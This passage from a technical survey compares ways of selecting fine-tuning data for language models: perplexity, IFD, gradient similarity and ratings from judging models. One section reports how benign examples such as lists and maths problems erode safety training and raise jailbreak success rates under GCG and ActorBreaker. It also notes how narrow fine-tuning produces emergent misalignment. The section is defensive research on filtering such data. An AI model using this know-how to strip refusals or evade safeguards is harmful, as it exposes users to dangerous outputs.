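| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |

Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may forget their safety training, or that learning to be more helpful may conflict with refusing. Larger parameter updates generally did more damage. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst affected.

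These experiments used whole datasets, so they could not show which examples did the damage. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for them by comparing gradients. An example's gradient lists how its loss would change with a small change in each parameter, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. If a model with parameters θ takes one training step on an example z, its loss on another example z′ falls by approximately

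$$\ell(z';\theta) - \ell(z';\theta') \approx \eta\,\langle \nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta),\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z';\theta)\rangle$$

where θ′ is the new set of parameters, η is the learning rate, and the angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. If z′ is a harmful response, a positive result means that training on z makes that response more likely.

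In a model with only two parameters, suppose a harmful response has gradient (1, 0) and two ordinary examples have gradients (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6). With a learning rate of 0.1, training on the first example lowers the harmful response's loss by 0.08, while training on the second raises it by 0.08. These changes depend on the ordinary examples' gradients and not on their losses, so the two examples could have the same perplexity.

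For each candidate, He and colleagues measured its gradient's similarity to the average gradient of ten harmful responses, then subtracted its similarity to the average for safe responses to the same requests. They used only the first ten response tokens, since these usually show whether a model is refusing. They also scaled all gradients to the same length, because the method otherwise favoured short responses. After removing openly harmful entries, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples at a time and measured the attack success rate:

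| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0 | 8.2 |
| 100 with the highest gradient scores | 66.5 | 53.3 |
| 100 with the lowest gradient scores | 3.8 | 17.5 |
| Whole dataset | 34.6 | 44.8 |

The 100 highest-scoring Alpaca examples did about as much damage as 100 openly harmful examples, which gave a rate of 65.8%. Low scores were a less reliable sign of safety than high scores were of harm. On Dolly, the lowest-scoring examples led to a higher rate than random ones, although results varied a lot between runs.

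Many of the high-scoring examples were lists or mathematics questions. Training on 100 randomly chosen Alpaca lists gave an attack success rate of 39.4%, and 100 mathematics questions gave 56.3%. Rewriting the responses in 100 random examples as lists raised the rate from 13.0% to 55.5%. He and colleagues suggest that such examples may teach the model to begin its responses with something other than a refusal.

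This is a concern for low-perplexity selection because lists and calculations have regular formats, and mathematics data often has low perplexity. But none of these studies fine-tuned a safety-trained model separately on low-, middle- and high-perplexity examples and compared the refusals of the resulting models. Low-perplexity selection could also preserve refusals if the scores come from the target model, since responses already familiar to that model cause less forgetting.

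### Filtering by gradient

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, applied the idea to a full-size pool, the 939,343 examples of Tulu 3. A full gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, so storing one for every example is impractical. Their method uses a small model, Qwen3 0.6B, and computes gradients only in its last four blocks of layers. It compresses the gradient of each layer into two lists of 32 numbers, u and v. The similarity of two examples is then

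$$s(z, z') = \sum_{\ell} (u_\ell \cdot u'_\ell)(v_\ell \cdot v'_\ell)$$

where the sum runs over the selected layers. Processing the whole pool took about an hour on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs.

Reddy and colleagues grouped 43,469 unsafe responses from a safety dataset into clusters, scored each Tulu 3 example by its similarity to them, and removed the highest-scoring 20%, leaving a dataset they call SafeTulu. They compared it with the full pool and with three other subsets, made by removing 20% at random, by a language model's ratings of content safety, and by He and colleagues' method.

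They tested the trained models with two attacks. GCG adds an automatically generated string to a harmful request, while ActorBreaker works towards the request through a series of harmless-looking questions. The table gives the attack success rates, averaged over three training runs.

| Training data | Qwen3 1.7B: GCG, ActorBreaker | Llama 3.2 1B: GCG, ActorBreaker | Olmo 2 1B: GCG, ActorBreaker | Llama 3.1 8B: GCG, ActorBreaker |
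|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 47.7, 43.0 | 38.0, 42.7 | 48.3, 47.0 | 11.7, 41.7 |
| Random removal | 52.0, 41.7 | 40.0, 43.3 | 48.0, 46.0 | 9.7, 43.7 |
| Safety ratings | 47.3, 39.7 | 39.0, 41.7 | 46.3, 45.7 | 8.7, 43.3 |
| He and colleagues' method | 46.3, 42.0 | 35.3, 43.3 | 49.0, 46.7 | 9.3, 41.3 |
| SafeTulu | 37.0, 36.3 | 30.3, 39.7 | 41.3, 43.3 | 7.0, 37.7 |

SafeTulu had the lowest rate in all eight comparisons. Gradients from the small model were also useful for larger models and for models from other families. On a test of how often models refuse harmless requests, the SafeTulu models scored within four points of the full-pool models, so the improvement did not come from refusing everything. Scores on knowledge, mathematics and programming mostly stayed close to those of the full pool. The protection is still modest, since ActorBreaker succeeded against the SafeTulu models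 in 36% to 43% of cases.

The comparison with safety ratings probably makes the gradient filter look better than it is. Tulu 3 contains little openly harmful text, so there were too few badly rated examples to fill the 20% quota, and random draws among equally rated examples seem to have made up much of the rest. The filter removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of seven very different subsets, as random draws would. It worked better with a smaller quota, as the GCG results for Llama 3.2 1B show:

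| Share removed | By safety ratings | By gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| 5% | 36.3 | 35.0 |
| 10% | 35.0 | 33.7 |
| 20% | 39.0 | 30.3 |
| 40% | 43.0 | 39.0 |

With each filter at its best setting, the gradient filter's advantage shrinks from 8.7 points to 4.7.

Removing 40% of the examples with the gradient-based filter made the model slightly less safe than removing none. This may be partly because the filter also removes refusals. It removed about 40% of the examples in two safety datasets, twice the overall rate, including some plain refusals. All the unsafe responses used for comparison answered harmful requests, so the similarity score probably reflects the subject of the request as well as whether the response complies.

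Reddy and colleagues also looked for patterns in the removed data. Relative to how common they were in each subset, the filter removed several kinds of example unusually often:

- Mathematics solutions in which a Python program failed with an error message, at 1.71 times the subset's usual rate.
- Simple requests to write a Python function, at 1.74 times the usual rate.
- General discussions of software architecture, at 1.75 times the usual rate.
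- Arithmetic told as a story, where the solution carries the quantities through a series of sentences.

The filter tended to keep problems that required algebra or calculus. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may reinforce a habit of immediate compliance. However, they call these patterns only suggestive and did not test whether they weaken safety. Response length does not fully explain the patterns, since the removed examples were clearly shorter in only six of eleven subsets.

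The results only partly match He and colleagues' finding about mathematics. The gradient filter removed 7.9%, 17.2% and 19.4% of the three mathematics subsets, all below the overall rate of 20%. The kind of mathematics may matter more than whether an example is mathematical.

A content check would probably not flag these examples. Wang, Zhang and colleagues warn that benign examples that weaken safety can escape toxicity detectors entirely. A perplexity filter may miss them too, because error messages and short functions follow fixed patterns and are probably easy to predict. This is an inference, since Reddy and colleagues did not include a perplexity filter in their comparison.

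Reddy and colleagues also tested whether gradients could identify training data that causes emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow fault makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. They compared 6,000 programs with security flaws, taken from earlier research that had produced this effect, to 6,000 secure ones, using harmful answers from the misaligned models as the reference. The AUROC for telling the two apart was 0.865 with a Mistral model but only 0.604 with a Qwen model.

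Before the fine-tuning on flawed programs, the AUROCs were 0.431 and 0.552, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The method would therefore not have worked as a filter before training in this case, though it could help trace the cause after a model has gone wrong.

*DataShield* (2026) uses a model's internal values instead of gradients. It compares these values for compliant responses and refusals, then ranks examples by how far they shift the values towards compliance. In most settings, it identified the most damaging examples better than the methods it was compared with.

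### Why safety training breaks so easily

Removing the most damaging examples may not be enough. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 random Alpaca examples, and the success rate of attacks on it rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. They gave two other copies of the model extra safety training first, which lowered both rates to 0%, but the same fine-tuning raised them to 85.7% and 59.6%.

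Guo and colleagues then chose the 100 examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. With one ranking method, the attack success rates for the three copies were 52.7%, 54.2% and 54.6%, compared with 76.2%, 83.0% and 63.4% for random examples. A second ranking method gave rates between 61.8% and 70.6%. They conclude that conflicting gradients affect how severe the damage is but are not necessary for it.

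The first ranking may not have been a fair test of gradient filtering. Guo and colleagues attribute it to He and colleagues, but mention only similarity to harmful examples when they describe it. He and colleagues had already found that scoring by this similarity alone did not identify safe data. The 100 Alpaca examples with the lowest scores gave a rate of 53.1%, compared with 3.8% when the score also took safe responses into account.

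To explain the fragility, Guo and colleagues measured how sensitive refusals are to changes in the parameters. They took N harmful requests, each with a refusal as the target response, and calculated for each part of the network

$$\hat{F} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\, g_i^{\top}$$

where g_i is the gradient of the log-probability of the i-th refusal. The largest eigenvalue of this matrix shows how strongly refusals respond to a change in the most sensitive direction. On average, that direction accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. Refusals therefore seem to depend on relatively few directions in the parameters. After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, the largest eigenvalue in the last layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science questions.

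Guo and colleagues argue that the model still detects harmful requests but no longer refuses them because of it. Their evidence is that copying the last layer's internal values from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of its preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model does very little computation after the last layer, so copying that layer's values should transfer almost any behaviour.

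The ease of repair is better evidence. Making every answer start with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut the attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1% for one fine-tuned copy and from 85.7% to 34.9% for another, without further training. But the fine-tuning damaged more than refusals, since it also lowered the original model's MMLU score from 68.6 to 55.0.

How a developer trains the model also matters. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, the original model had an attack success rate of 2.4% with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, and 75.4% without it. With 5,000 examples, the rate under LoRA rose to 44.8%. A score based on the example alone, such as perplexity, cannot account for these differences.

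In these experiments, ten safety examples were enough to bring the attack success rate back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, and 50 were enough after 5,000. A developer who fine-tunes a safety-trained model may therefore gain more from adding a few safety examples and then testing the model's refusals than from filtering the pool.

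## Perplexity filters compared with quality scores from a judging model

Perplexity does not directly measure whether a response is correct, helpful or harmless. A developer can instead have another language model score responses on these qualities and select examples by score. These scores usually take more computation than perplexity from a small model, and they also contain errors.

### How a judging model scores an example

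The simplest way to get a quality score from a judging model is to prompt it for a numerical rating of each instruction-response pair, using a fixed template. The developer then keeps the pairs rated above a threshold. Chen and colleagues selected the AlpaGasus data this way, with ChatGPT as the judge. In *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems*, Pang, Wei and colleagues (2024) used whole numbers from 0 to 5 and asked about qualities such as rarity, complexity and informativeness.

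Whole-number ratings produce many ties. Pang and colleagues had three models rate a pool of 300,000 examples. Their overlap figures imply that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the top rating to about 4,200 examples, while a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model gave it to about 490. A developer who wants 10,000 examples has to take most of them from lower ratings and needs another rule to choose among the examples tied at the cutoff.

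A probability gives a finer score than a rating. In *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs*, Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues (2026) describe Ask-LLM, a method that shows the judge a text and asks whether it would be informative for pretraining. The prompt defines an informative text as well formatted, with some usable knowledge of the world and no harmful content. The score is the probability that the judge gives to the token "yes". Sachdeva and colleagues found numeric ratings poorly calibrated unless the prompt had very detailed criteria. An Ask-LLM score, like perplexity, takes a single forward pass, so the compute depends mainly on the size of the judge.

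For a large pool, developers often have a strong model rate a sample and then train a smaller scorer to imitate the ratings. DEITA, a widely used selection method, uses a 13-billion-parameter Llama model trained on ChatGPT's ratings of complexity and quality. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) did the same for pretraining text in *DataMan*. They paid $13,858 to have GPT-4 rate 35,700 documents, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the ratings and used it to score 447 billion tokens. At 39 cents a document, rating the whole corpus with GPT-4 would have cost about $170 million. The small model gave the same overall rating as GPT-4 on 81.3% of test documents.

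The DataMan criteria came from perplexity. Peng and colleagues asked GPT-4 what was unusual about documents from the top and bottom 2% of the perplexity ranking. Its answers led to 13 criteria, such as accuracy, coherence and creativity, plus an overall score. GPT-4's ratings agreed with those of human readers more than 95% of the time, but the check used only 20 documents, chosen to be either clearly good or clearly bad.

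Reward models are a third source of judged scores. They learn from people's choices between two responses and give each response a number r. In the usual formulation, the probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 is

$$P(1 \text{ preferred to } 2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

so a gap of 1 means a 73% chance and a gap of 2 means 88%. The training data usually compare responses to the same instruction, and the gap has a clear meaning only in that case. A filter uses the same numbers to compare responses to different instructions, which the training never taught the model to do.

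### Two answers under each score

Suppose that a pool contains two answers to "Why is winter colder than summer?" The first is fluent but wrong: "Winter is colder because the Earth is farther from the Sun at that time of year." The second is correct but oddly worded: "Axis of Earth is leaning, so in winter low comes the light and short are the days." These scores are invented but plausible:

| Score | Fluent but wrong | Correct but odd |
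|---|---|---|
| Response perplexity | 3 | 24 |
| Perplexity without the instruction | 5 | 60 |
| Perplexity ratio (IFD) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Judged accuracy, 0 to 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Judged overall quality, 0 to 5 | 3 | 3 |

Low-perplexity selection and high-IFD selection both keep the wrong answer. High-perplexity selection keeps the correct answer, but only because of its broken English, and it would keep a wrong answer written the same way. A judge that rates accuracy can tell the two apart. If the prompt asks about overall quality, the correct answer may lose as much for its odd wording as it gains for its content. A reward model could favour either answer, depending on whether the people who supplied its training data noticed such mistakes.

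The accuracy rating is only as reliable as the judge's knowledge. One instruction in Pang and colleagues' pool asks which part of Donald Trump was injured by a gunshot in 2024, and the response states that he has not been shot. GPT-4 rated the pair 5 and a human rated it 1. GPT-4's training data probably contained no text about the shooting, which would explain the high rating. A judge that has learned a common misconception also overrates answers that repeat it, and a filter that keeps low-perplexity responses would probably keep those answers too.

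### IFD against ChatGPT and reward scores

In *Superfiltering*, Li and colleagues compared their IFD filter with quality scores from a judging model. They trained LLaMA2-7B on equal-sized subsets of Alpaca, and GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers to 218 test instructions. A winning score above 1 favours the model trained on the subset chosen using GPT-2's IFD scores.

| GPT-2 IFD compared with | 5% of Alpaca | 10% | 15% | Filtering time of the other method |
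|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT ratings | 1.028 | 1.174 | 1.170 | 120 minutes |
| Reward model | 1.280 | 1.096 | 1.147 | 1,400 minutes |
| IFD from LLaMA2-7B | 0.853 | 0.761 | 0.927 | 161 minutes |

GPT-2 took 8 minutes. The GPT-2 selection had a net lead over the ChatGPT selection of about 6 of the 218 comparisons at 5%, which could easily be chance, and about 38 and 37 at the two larger sizes. Ties may have weakened the ChatGPT selection, because if many pairs share the top rating, choosing the best 5% is partly random.

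The times depend more on how Li and colleagues ran the methods than on the methods themselves. ChatGPT took 120 minutes largely because of the provider's limits on requests. The reward model, a version of DeBERTa with a few hundred million parameters, took 1,400 minutes, or 1.6 seconds per pair. That is very slow for a model of this size, so a better implementation would probably close much of the gap.

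These results are for IFD and don't apply to plain perplexity, which did far worse than random selection in the same paper. ChatGPT's ratings came close to IFD at 5%, so they would almost certainly have beaten plain perplexity in a direct comparison. ChatGPT was also an early judging model, and the pool contained many poor responses.

### Prompted ratings in pretraining

The largest comparison of prompted ratings with perplexity itself comes from pretraining. Sachdeva and colleagues tested 22 selection methods in 220 training runs on T5, an older type of language model, at 60 million and 800 million parameters. The methods selected between 10% and 80% of C4, a pool of 184 billion tokens of web text. Every run used 524 billion tokens, so a model trained on 10% of the pool went through each text about 28 times.

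The next table gives results for the 800-million-parameter model. The second column is the estimated size of a model that would do equally well after training on the whole pool.

| Training data | Equivalent model size | MMLU | BBH | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 800 million | 40.7 | 33.6 | 73.0 |
| Random 10% | 713 million | 41.8 | 33.6 | 71.5 |
| Lowest-perplexity 10% | 301 million | 36.8 | 33.8 | 60.9 |
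| Highest-rated 10% (Ask-LLM) | 1.5 billion | 44.2 | 37.1 | 78.2 |

The table overstates the advantage of judging, because the judge was a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model and the perplexity scores came from a 60-million-parameter T5 model. Sachdeva and colleagues also ran a fairer test, with T5 models for perplexity and instruction-tuned T5 models of the same sizes as judges. Ask-LLM still did consistently better. Even the second-smallest judge beat perplexity from any of the five T5 models at most selection sizes. Larger judges became more useful as the target model grew, while larger perplexity models did not.

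The selected texts suggest why Ask-LLM did better than perplexity filtering. Perplexity filtering kept questions without answers and texts that repeated common phrases, and it rejected a detailed account of an art installation in Manchester because of its uncommon word combinations. Ask-LLM avoided these mistakes. When the selection covered 60% or more of the pool, though, several methods that need less compute did nearly as well.

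Sachdeva and colleagues tested only the low end of the perplexity ranking, while Peng and colleagues tested both ends. For each test, Peng's team selected 30 billion tokens, trained a new 1.3-billion-parameter model on them for one pass, and averaged its scores on ten tasks. The perplexity scores came from a 2.7-billion-parameter model, nearly twice the size of the DataMan scorer.

| Training data | Average of ten tasks |
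|---|---|
| Random | 44.9 |
| Random, 50% more data | 46.8 |
| Lowest perplexity | 41.7 |
| Highest perplexity | 43.5 |
| Overall rating 1 | 38.4 |
| Overall rating 3 | 44.6 |
| Overall rating 5 | 49.1 |

Training on the top-rated documents produced a better model than training on 50% more data chosen at random. Results improved with every step up the rating scale, while selecting documents from either end of the perplexity ranking did worse than random selection. The ratings therefore carried useful information that perplexity did not.

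These two studies are strong evidence against filtering pretraining data by keeping only one end of the perplexity ranking. They are weaker evidence about instruction data, where every example already answers a request and a much smaller share is junk. A judging model that is good at telling an article from a list of search terms may be worse at telling a good answer from an adequate one.

### Reward scores, perplexity and loss after training

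*Instruction Mining* relates reward scores and perplexity to the results of training on instruction data. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned 129 models, each on its own mix of 1,000 examples drawn in random proportions from Alpaca, Open Assistant, StackExchange and wikiHow. They then measured each model's loss on GPT-4's answers to 80 test instructions.

Taken one at a time, both indicators predicted the outcome. Sets with higher perplexity led to higher loss, and sets with higher reward scores led to lower loss. The final formula, which leaves out perplexity, is

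$$\log L \approx 0.0274 - 0.0078\,R + 0.4421\,U - 0.3212\,N - 0.1520\,C$$

Here L is the loss after training, R is the average reward score, and U, N and C are automatic ratings of understandability, naturalness and coherence. The formula explained 52% of the variation between the sets.

Perplexity may have dropped out of the regression because it overlapped with the reward score, not because it was useless. One set had an average reward of 2.93, a perplexity of 2.62 and a loss of 0.960, while another had a reward of 0.11, a perplexity of 4.71 and a loss of 1.048. When two indicators move together, adding the second to a regression often improves it little. Here, both may change with the share of each source in the mixture, so the result may not hold for examples within one source.

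Cao and colleagues also removed one indicator at a time, refitted the formula, and trained on the 1,000 best examples from OpenOrca. Without the reward score, the loss on the original kind of test rose from 0.958 to 0.988. On questions from MT-Bench, it rose from 0.711 to 0.762, worse than the 0.746 for random selection. Removing any other indicator had a smaller effect on the MT-Bench loss.

Lower loss did not mean better benchmark results. With 10,000 training examples, the model trained on the selected examples averaged 58.65 over four multiple-choice benchmarks, compared with 58.74 for random selection. With 40,000, the averages were 59.25 and 58.95, respectively. The loss measured how well a model predicted GPT-4's answers, so a lower loss may have reflected similarity to GPT-4's style more than knowledge.

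### Rating errors and their correction

Pang and colleagues looked for errors in ratings of instruction data and proposed a method, DS2, to correct them. Their three judging models often disagreed. GPT-4o-mini gave the same rating to only 5.5% of the examples that Llama rated 5. For Mistral the figure was 24.2%.

DS2 first estimates how often a judge makes each kind of error, without using any human ratings. It describes the errors with a table of probabilities,

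$$T_{ij} = P(\text{rated } j \mid \text{true score } i)$$

and assumes that examples with similar embeddings (vectors that represent their meaning) have the same true score. Disagreement between the ratings of close neighbours then reveals the error rate. In the simplest case, with only two ratings and a judge that is right with probability q, two neighbours get the same rating with probability

$$a = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

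If neighbouring examples get the same rating 68% of the time, the judge is right 80% of the time, assuming it does better than chance. DS2 uses the same idea with six ratings and groups of three neighbours. By its estimates, GPT-4o-mini's errors were mostly of one point, while Mistral gave a 1 to 48% of the examples that deserved a 3.

The next step is to estimate how many of the N_j examples with rating j are wrongly rated:

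$$\tilde{N}_j \approx N_j\left(1 - \frac{T_{jj}\,p_j}{P(\text{rated } j)}\right)$$

where p_j is the estimated share of the pool that deserves rating j. Suppose that 1,000 examples, 4% of a pool, have a 5, that 5% of the pool deserves a 5, and that the judge recognises 60% of those. Then 0.6 × 0.05 / 0.04, or 75%, of the ratings are right and 250 are wrong. DS2 picks the 250 examples that agree least with their neighbours and moves them towards the neighbours' ratings. An extra step limits these changes, because otherwise many good examples would slide towards the most common rating, usually 3.

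The weak point of correcting ratings by neighbours is the assumption that answers with similar embeddings deserve similar ratings. A right and a wrong answer to the same question use nearly the same words, so their embeddings are close even though their ratings should differ. The correction can remove random noise, but it probably cannot catch a fluent factual error, and it may lower the rating of a correct answer surrounded by wrong ones.

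After correcting the ratings, DS2 selects the highest-rated examples and prefers unusual ones among those with equal ratings. Pang and colleagues tested it on a pool made from five datasets, including FLAN V2, WizardLM and Alpaca. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 of the 300,000 examples at a time, with these results when GPT-4o-mini supplied the ratings:

| Training data | Average | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA | TyDiQA | BBH |
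|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 57.7 | 61.0 | 63.5 | 42.0 | 62.8 | 59.1 |
| Random | 57.4 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 39.1 | 61.1 | 61.3 |
| Perplexity | 56.3 | 55.5 | 63.1 | 40.4 | 62.1 | 60.2 |
| AlpaGasus | 58.1 | 66.0 | 63.4 | 42.6 | 59.4 | 59.1 |
| DEITA | 59.7 | 60.0 | 64.5 | 50.1 | 63.7 | 60.3 |
| DS2, uncorrected ratings | 60.2 | 62.0 | 63.3 | 51.5 | 64.3 | 59.7 |
| DS2 | 61.4 | 67.5 | 64.0 | 50.3 | 66.1 | 59.0 |

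TyDiQA is a set of questions in several languages. The perplexity filter probably kept the examples with the highest perplexity, since Pang and colleagues describe high perplexity as a sign of difficulty or rarity. The filter's deficit against random selection comes entirely from GSM8K, and its average on the other four benchmarks was slightly higher than random selection's.

Selecting by ratings alone helped surprisingly little. AlpaGasus, which takes the highest-rated examples and ignores variety, averaged only 0.7 points more than random selection. DEITA and DS2, which also favor examples unlike the others, did clearly better, even with uncorrected ratings. This fits the argument that coverage is valuable in itself. However, more than half of the full method's four-point lead over random selection comes from TruthfulQA, so the improvement is narrower than the average suggests.

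Correcting the ratings raised the average score by 1.4 points for AlpaGasus, 0.9 for DEITA and 1.2 for DS2. With Mistral as the target model, the gains were 0.2, 1.5 and 0.5 points, respectively. The choice of judge mattered less than expected from the judges' estimated error rates. DS2 averaged 60.7 with uncorrected ratings from the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, half a point more than with uncorrected ratings from GPT-4o-mini.

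Pang and colleagues did not test IFD. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) compares IFD with random selection on newer target models that were already instruction-tuned. It selected 10,000 examples from each of three pools and averaged the results over five random seeds:

| Pool | LLaMA3-8B: random, IFD | Qwen2.5-7B: random, IFD |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-GPT4 | 46.06, 48.92 | 66.76, 67.24 |
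| WizardLM | 48.03, 50.19 | 64.74, 64.13 |
| CoT (worked reasoning) | 38.65, 44.30 | 60.13, 61.84 |

IFD improved the Llama model's results by two to six points on all three pools. With the stronger Qwen model, its advantage was much smaller, and on WizardLM it did slightly worse than random selection. These gains are not directly comparable with those in the DS2 experiments, which used different pools and benchmarks.

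### Whether judges favour predictable text

If judging models gave higher ratings to predictable text, those ratings would partly duplicate perplexity scores. A judging model and a low-perplexity filter would then keep many of the same examples and make many of the same mistakes, so combining them would help little.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, tested for this preference in judges that choose between two answers. They took questions from a multilingual version of MMLU and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one, with one answer in English and the other in another language. They also measured how predictable each answer was to the judge. To keep differences in phrasing from affecting the scores, they had GPT-4.1 rewrite both answers in the judge's style, then counted only the tokens that carried the answer.

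M-Prometheus-14B, a model trained for multilingual judging, tended to prefer the more predictable answer. Its preference had a correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4 with the difference in log perplexity, so predictability accounted for only 9% to 16% of the variation in its preferences.

This modest correlation could appear even if the judge is unbiased. If the judge can answer a question correctly, the correct option is more predictable to it, and it should choose that option regardless of predictability. To isolate a preference for predictability, an experiment would have to vary the wording while keeping correctness fixed.

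The same study found a preference for English that perplexity could not fully explain. At an equal difference in perplexity, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one. The language of the answer explained the most beyond perplexity for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba. Replacing a perplexity filter with a judge may therefore not protect good examples in such languages.

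Judging models' ratings of training data seem to overlap little with perplexity. Sachdeva and colleagues compared rankings of 500,000 texts using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau between judging models and perplexity models ranged from −0.05 to 0.08. Even at 0.08, only 54% of pairs of texts are in the same order in both rankings. Rankings from perplexity models of different sizes agreed well, with tau above 0.6.

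The judges' scores also correlated weakly with each other, from −0.11 to 0.42, and noise in a score limits how strongly it can correlate with anything. But even the three judges that agreed most, with correlations of about 0.4, had correlations of only 0.02 to 0.08 with perplexity. Despite these disagreements, data selected by different judges often produced equally good target models. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest that this is because the result depends on the training set as a whole and not on particular texts.

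Peng and colleagues found a slightly stronger relation, with a rank correlation of 0.20 between a document's overall rating and its average log-probability. Better-rated documents were therefore a little more predictable. If the two scores were jointly normal, the top 10% by rating and the most predictable 10% would share about 18% of their documents, compared with 10% by chance. The correlation was 0.30 for accuracy and 0.51 for well-structured text, but −0.48 for creativity. The overlap between the two scores therefore depends on which qualities the prompt emphasises. Emphasising tidy structure brings back some of the effects of low-perplexity selection, whereas less predictable text is favoured when the prompt emphasises creativity.

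### When a judging model also marks the test

Many of these experiments use a language model twice, once to rate the training data and again to compare the trained models. If both judges favor long, confident answers in a certain format, the filter will select such answers, the target model will learn to write them, and the second judge will score its replies higher even if they are no more correct.

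DataMan shows how much a model's judgments can differ from benchmark scores. Its quality scorer is based on ratings from GPT-4. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned the target models on 10,000 conversations, then had GPT-4o compare the models' answers. The model pretrained on top-rated documents won 78.5% of comparisons with a model trained on documents chosen for educational value, the strongest earlier method. On the ten benchmark tasks, it led by only 2.4 points (49.1 to 46.7). Better writing could explain part of this contrast, but so could preferences shared by GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

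A perplexity-based filter can also benefit from judging models' tendency to prefer long answers, even when no judge is used to select the data. High-IFD selection favours long responses. In Ivison and colleagues' experiment with the smaller pool, it scored far above random selection on AlpacaEval, where a model compares the answers, but far below random selection on SQuAD, where a correct answer is penalised for being long. Reporting only one of these benchmarks would have made IFD look like either a great success or a failure.

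GPT-4 was the only judge in the comparison of IFD with ChatGPT ratings. Biases shared by ChatGPT and GPT-4 could have helped the ratings, and GPT-4's bias toward detail could have helped IFD. The experiment cannot separate these effects from real differences in quality.

Li and colleagues had three people check part of their results. Given answers to 100 instructions, the human readers preferred the model trained on 5% of Alpaca to the one trained on the full pool by 50 to 32, with 18 ties. On Alpaca-GPT4, the result was 49 to 46, with 5 ties. The corresponding winning scores of 1.18 and 1.03 are close to the 1.133 and 1.014 from GPT-4, so GPT-4 was a fair stand-in for human preference here, although people may like long answers too. The human readers did not compare the IFD selection with the ChatGPT selection.

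*Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025) still compares its method with IFD, AlpaGasus and DEITA by win rate, using LLaMA2-7B and Alpaca. The DS2 benchmarks are more informative in this respect because they score answers against fixed references by exact match or word overlap.

Benchmarks scored by a judging model can also miss differences between training sets. Mirza, Weber and Küch (2025), in *Stratified Selective Sampling for Instruction Tuning with Dedicated Scoring Strategy*, found that MT-Bench, which uses a model to rate conversations, barely distinguished between their selection methods. They suggest this happened because every selection contained GPT-4 responses, which are known to raise MT-Bench scores, so all the target models had learned the style that the judge rates highly.

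### Combining the scores

Selecting for high perplexity or high IFD can find demanding examples, but it also picks out mistakes. A judging model can remove many of those mistakes but may give full marks to thousands of easy, similar answers. One way to combine the two methods is to multiply a difficulty score f by a quality score q, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A hard example with a wrong answer might have f = 0.9 and q = 0.1, which gives 0.09, while a moderately hard example with a good answer might have f = 0.6 and q = 0.8, which gives 0.48.

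Mirza and colleagues used this product, although their difficulty score did not come from perplexity. They tested 18 models on 20,000 examples and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict how often an average model would fail. For quality, they used different judges for different tasks:

- For mathematics, a reward model scores every step of the solution, and the lowest score counts, since one wrong step spoils the rest.
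- For programming, a model checks whether the code works and writes an improved version. The score is higher if little needed changing, and halved if the code was wrong.
- For writing and brainstorming, a program or a model checks each explicit requirement, such as a word limit.
- For the remaining tasks, the DEITA scorer rates overall quality.

These judges were useful but far from reliable. The programming judge was correct about 70% of the time on a test set of model-written code. The judge of explicit requirements had a correlation of only 0.523 with the correct result on single responses. When its scores were averaged over many responses, it ranked ten models almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.995, but 0.523 is the relevant figure for a filter because a filter has to decide about single examples.

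Mirza and colleagues then selected 100,000 examples from a pool of 707,000, with a fixed share for each kind of task and one high-scoring example from each cluster of similar ones. Averaged over five target models and 13 benchmarks, their selection produced larger gains than random selection, DEITA, the longest responses or the whole pool. It also beat selection by quality alone, by difficulty alone and by the product of the two without the clusters and fixed shares. With Mistral-7B, 50,000 examples were enough to beat the full pool. But when two kinds of task made up nearly all of the pool, no method clearly beat random selection.

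Scoring the pool takes roughly 70% to 105% of the compute needed to train a 7-billion-parameter target model on it for one pass, assuming each scorer reads every whole example once. The quality judges have between 7 and 14 billion parameters, and every example also goes through the difficulty model. Some judges also have to write text, which takes more compute. The selection is therefore worthwhile mainly when a developer trains for several passes, trains a larger model or reuses the scores.

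Sachdeva and colleagues' figures also show that scoring used nearly all the compute that data selection saved in the first training run. Scoring C4 with their second-largest T5 judge took 10 units of accelerator time, and training the 800-million-parameter model took 24. Training on the selected data reached the same result 44% earlier, so the total with scoring was 0.56 × 24 + 10, or 23.4 units. Any later run could reuse the scores.

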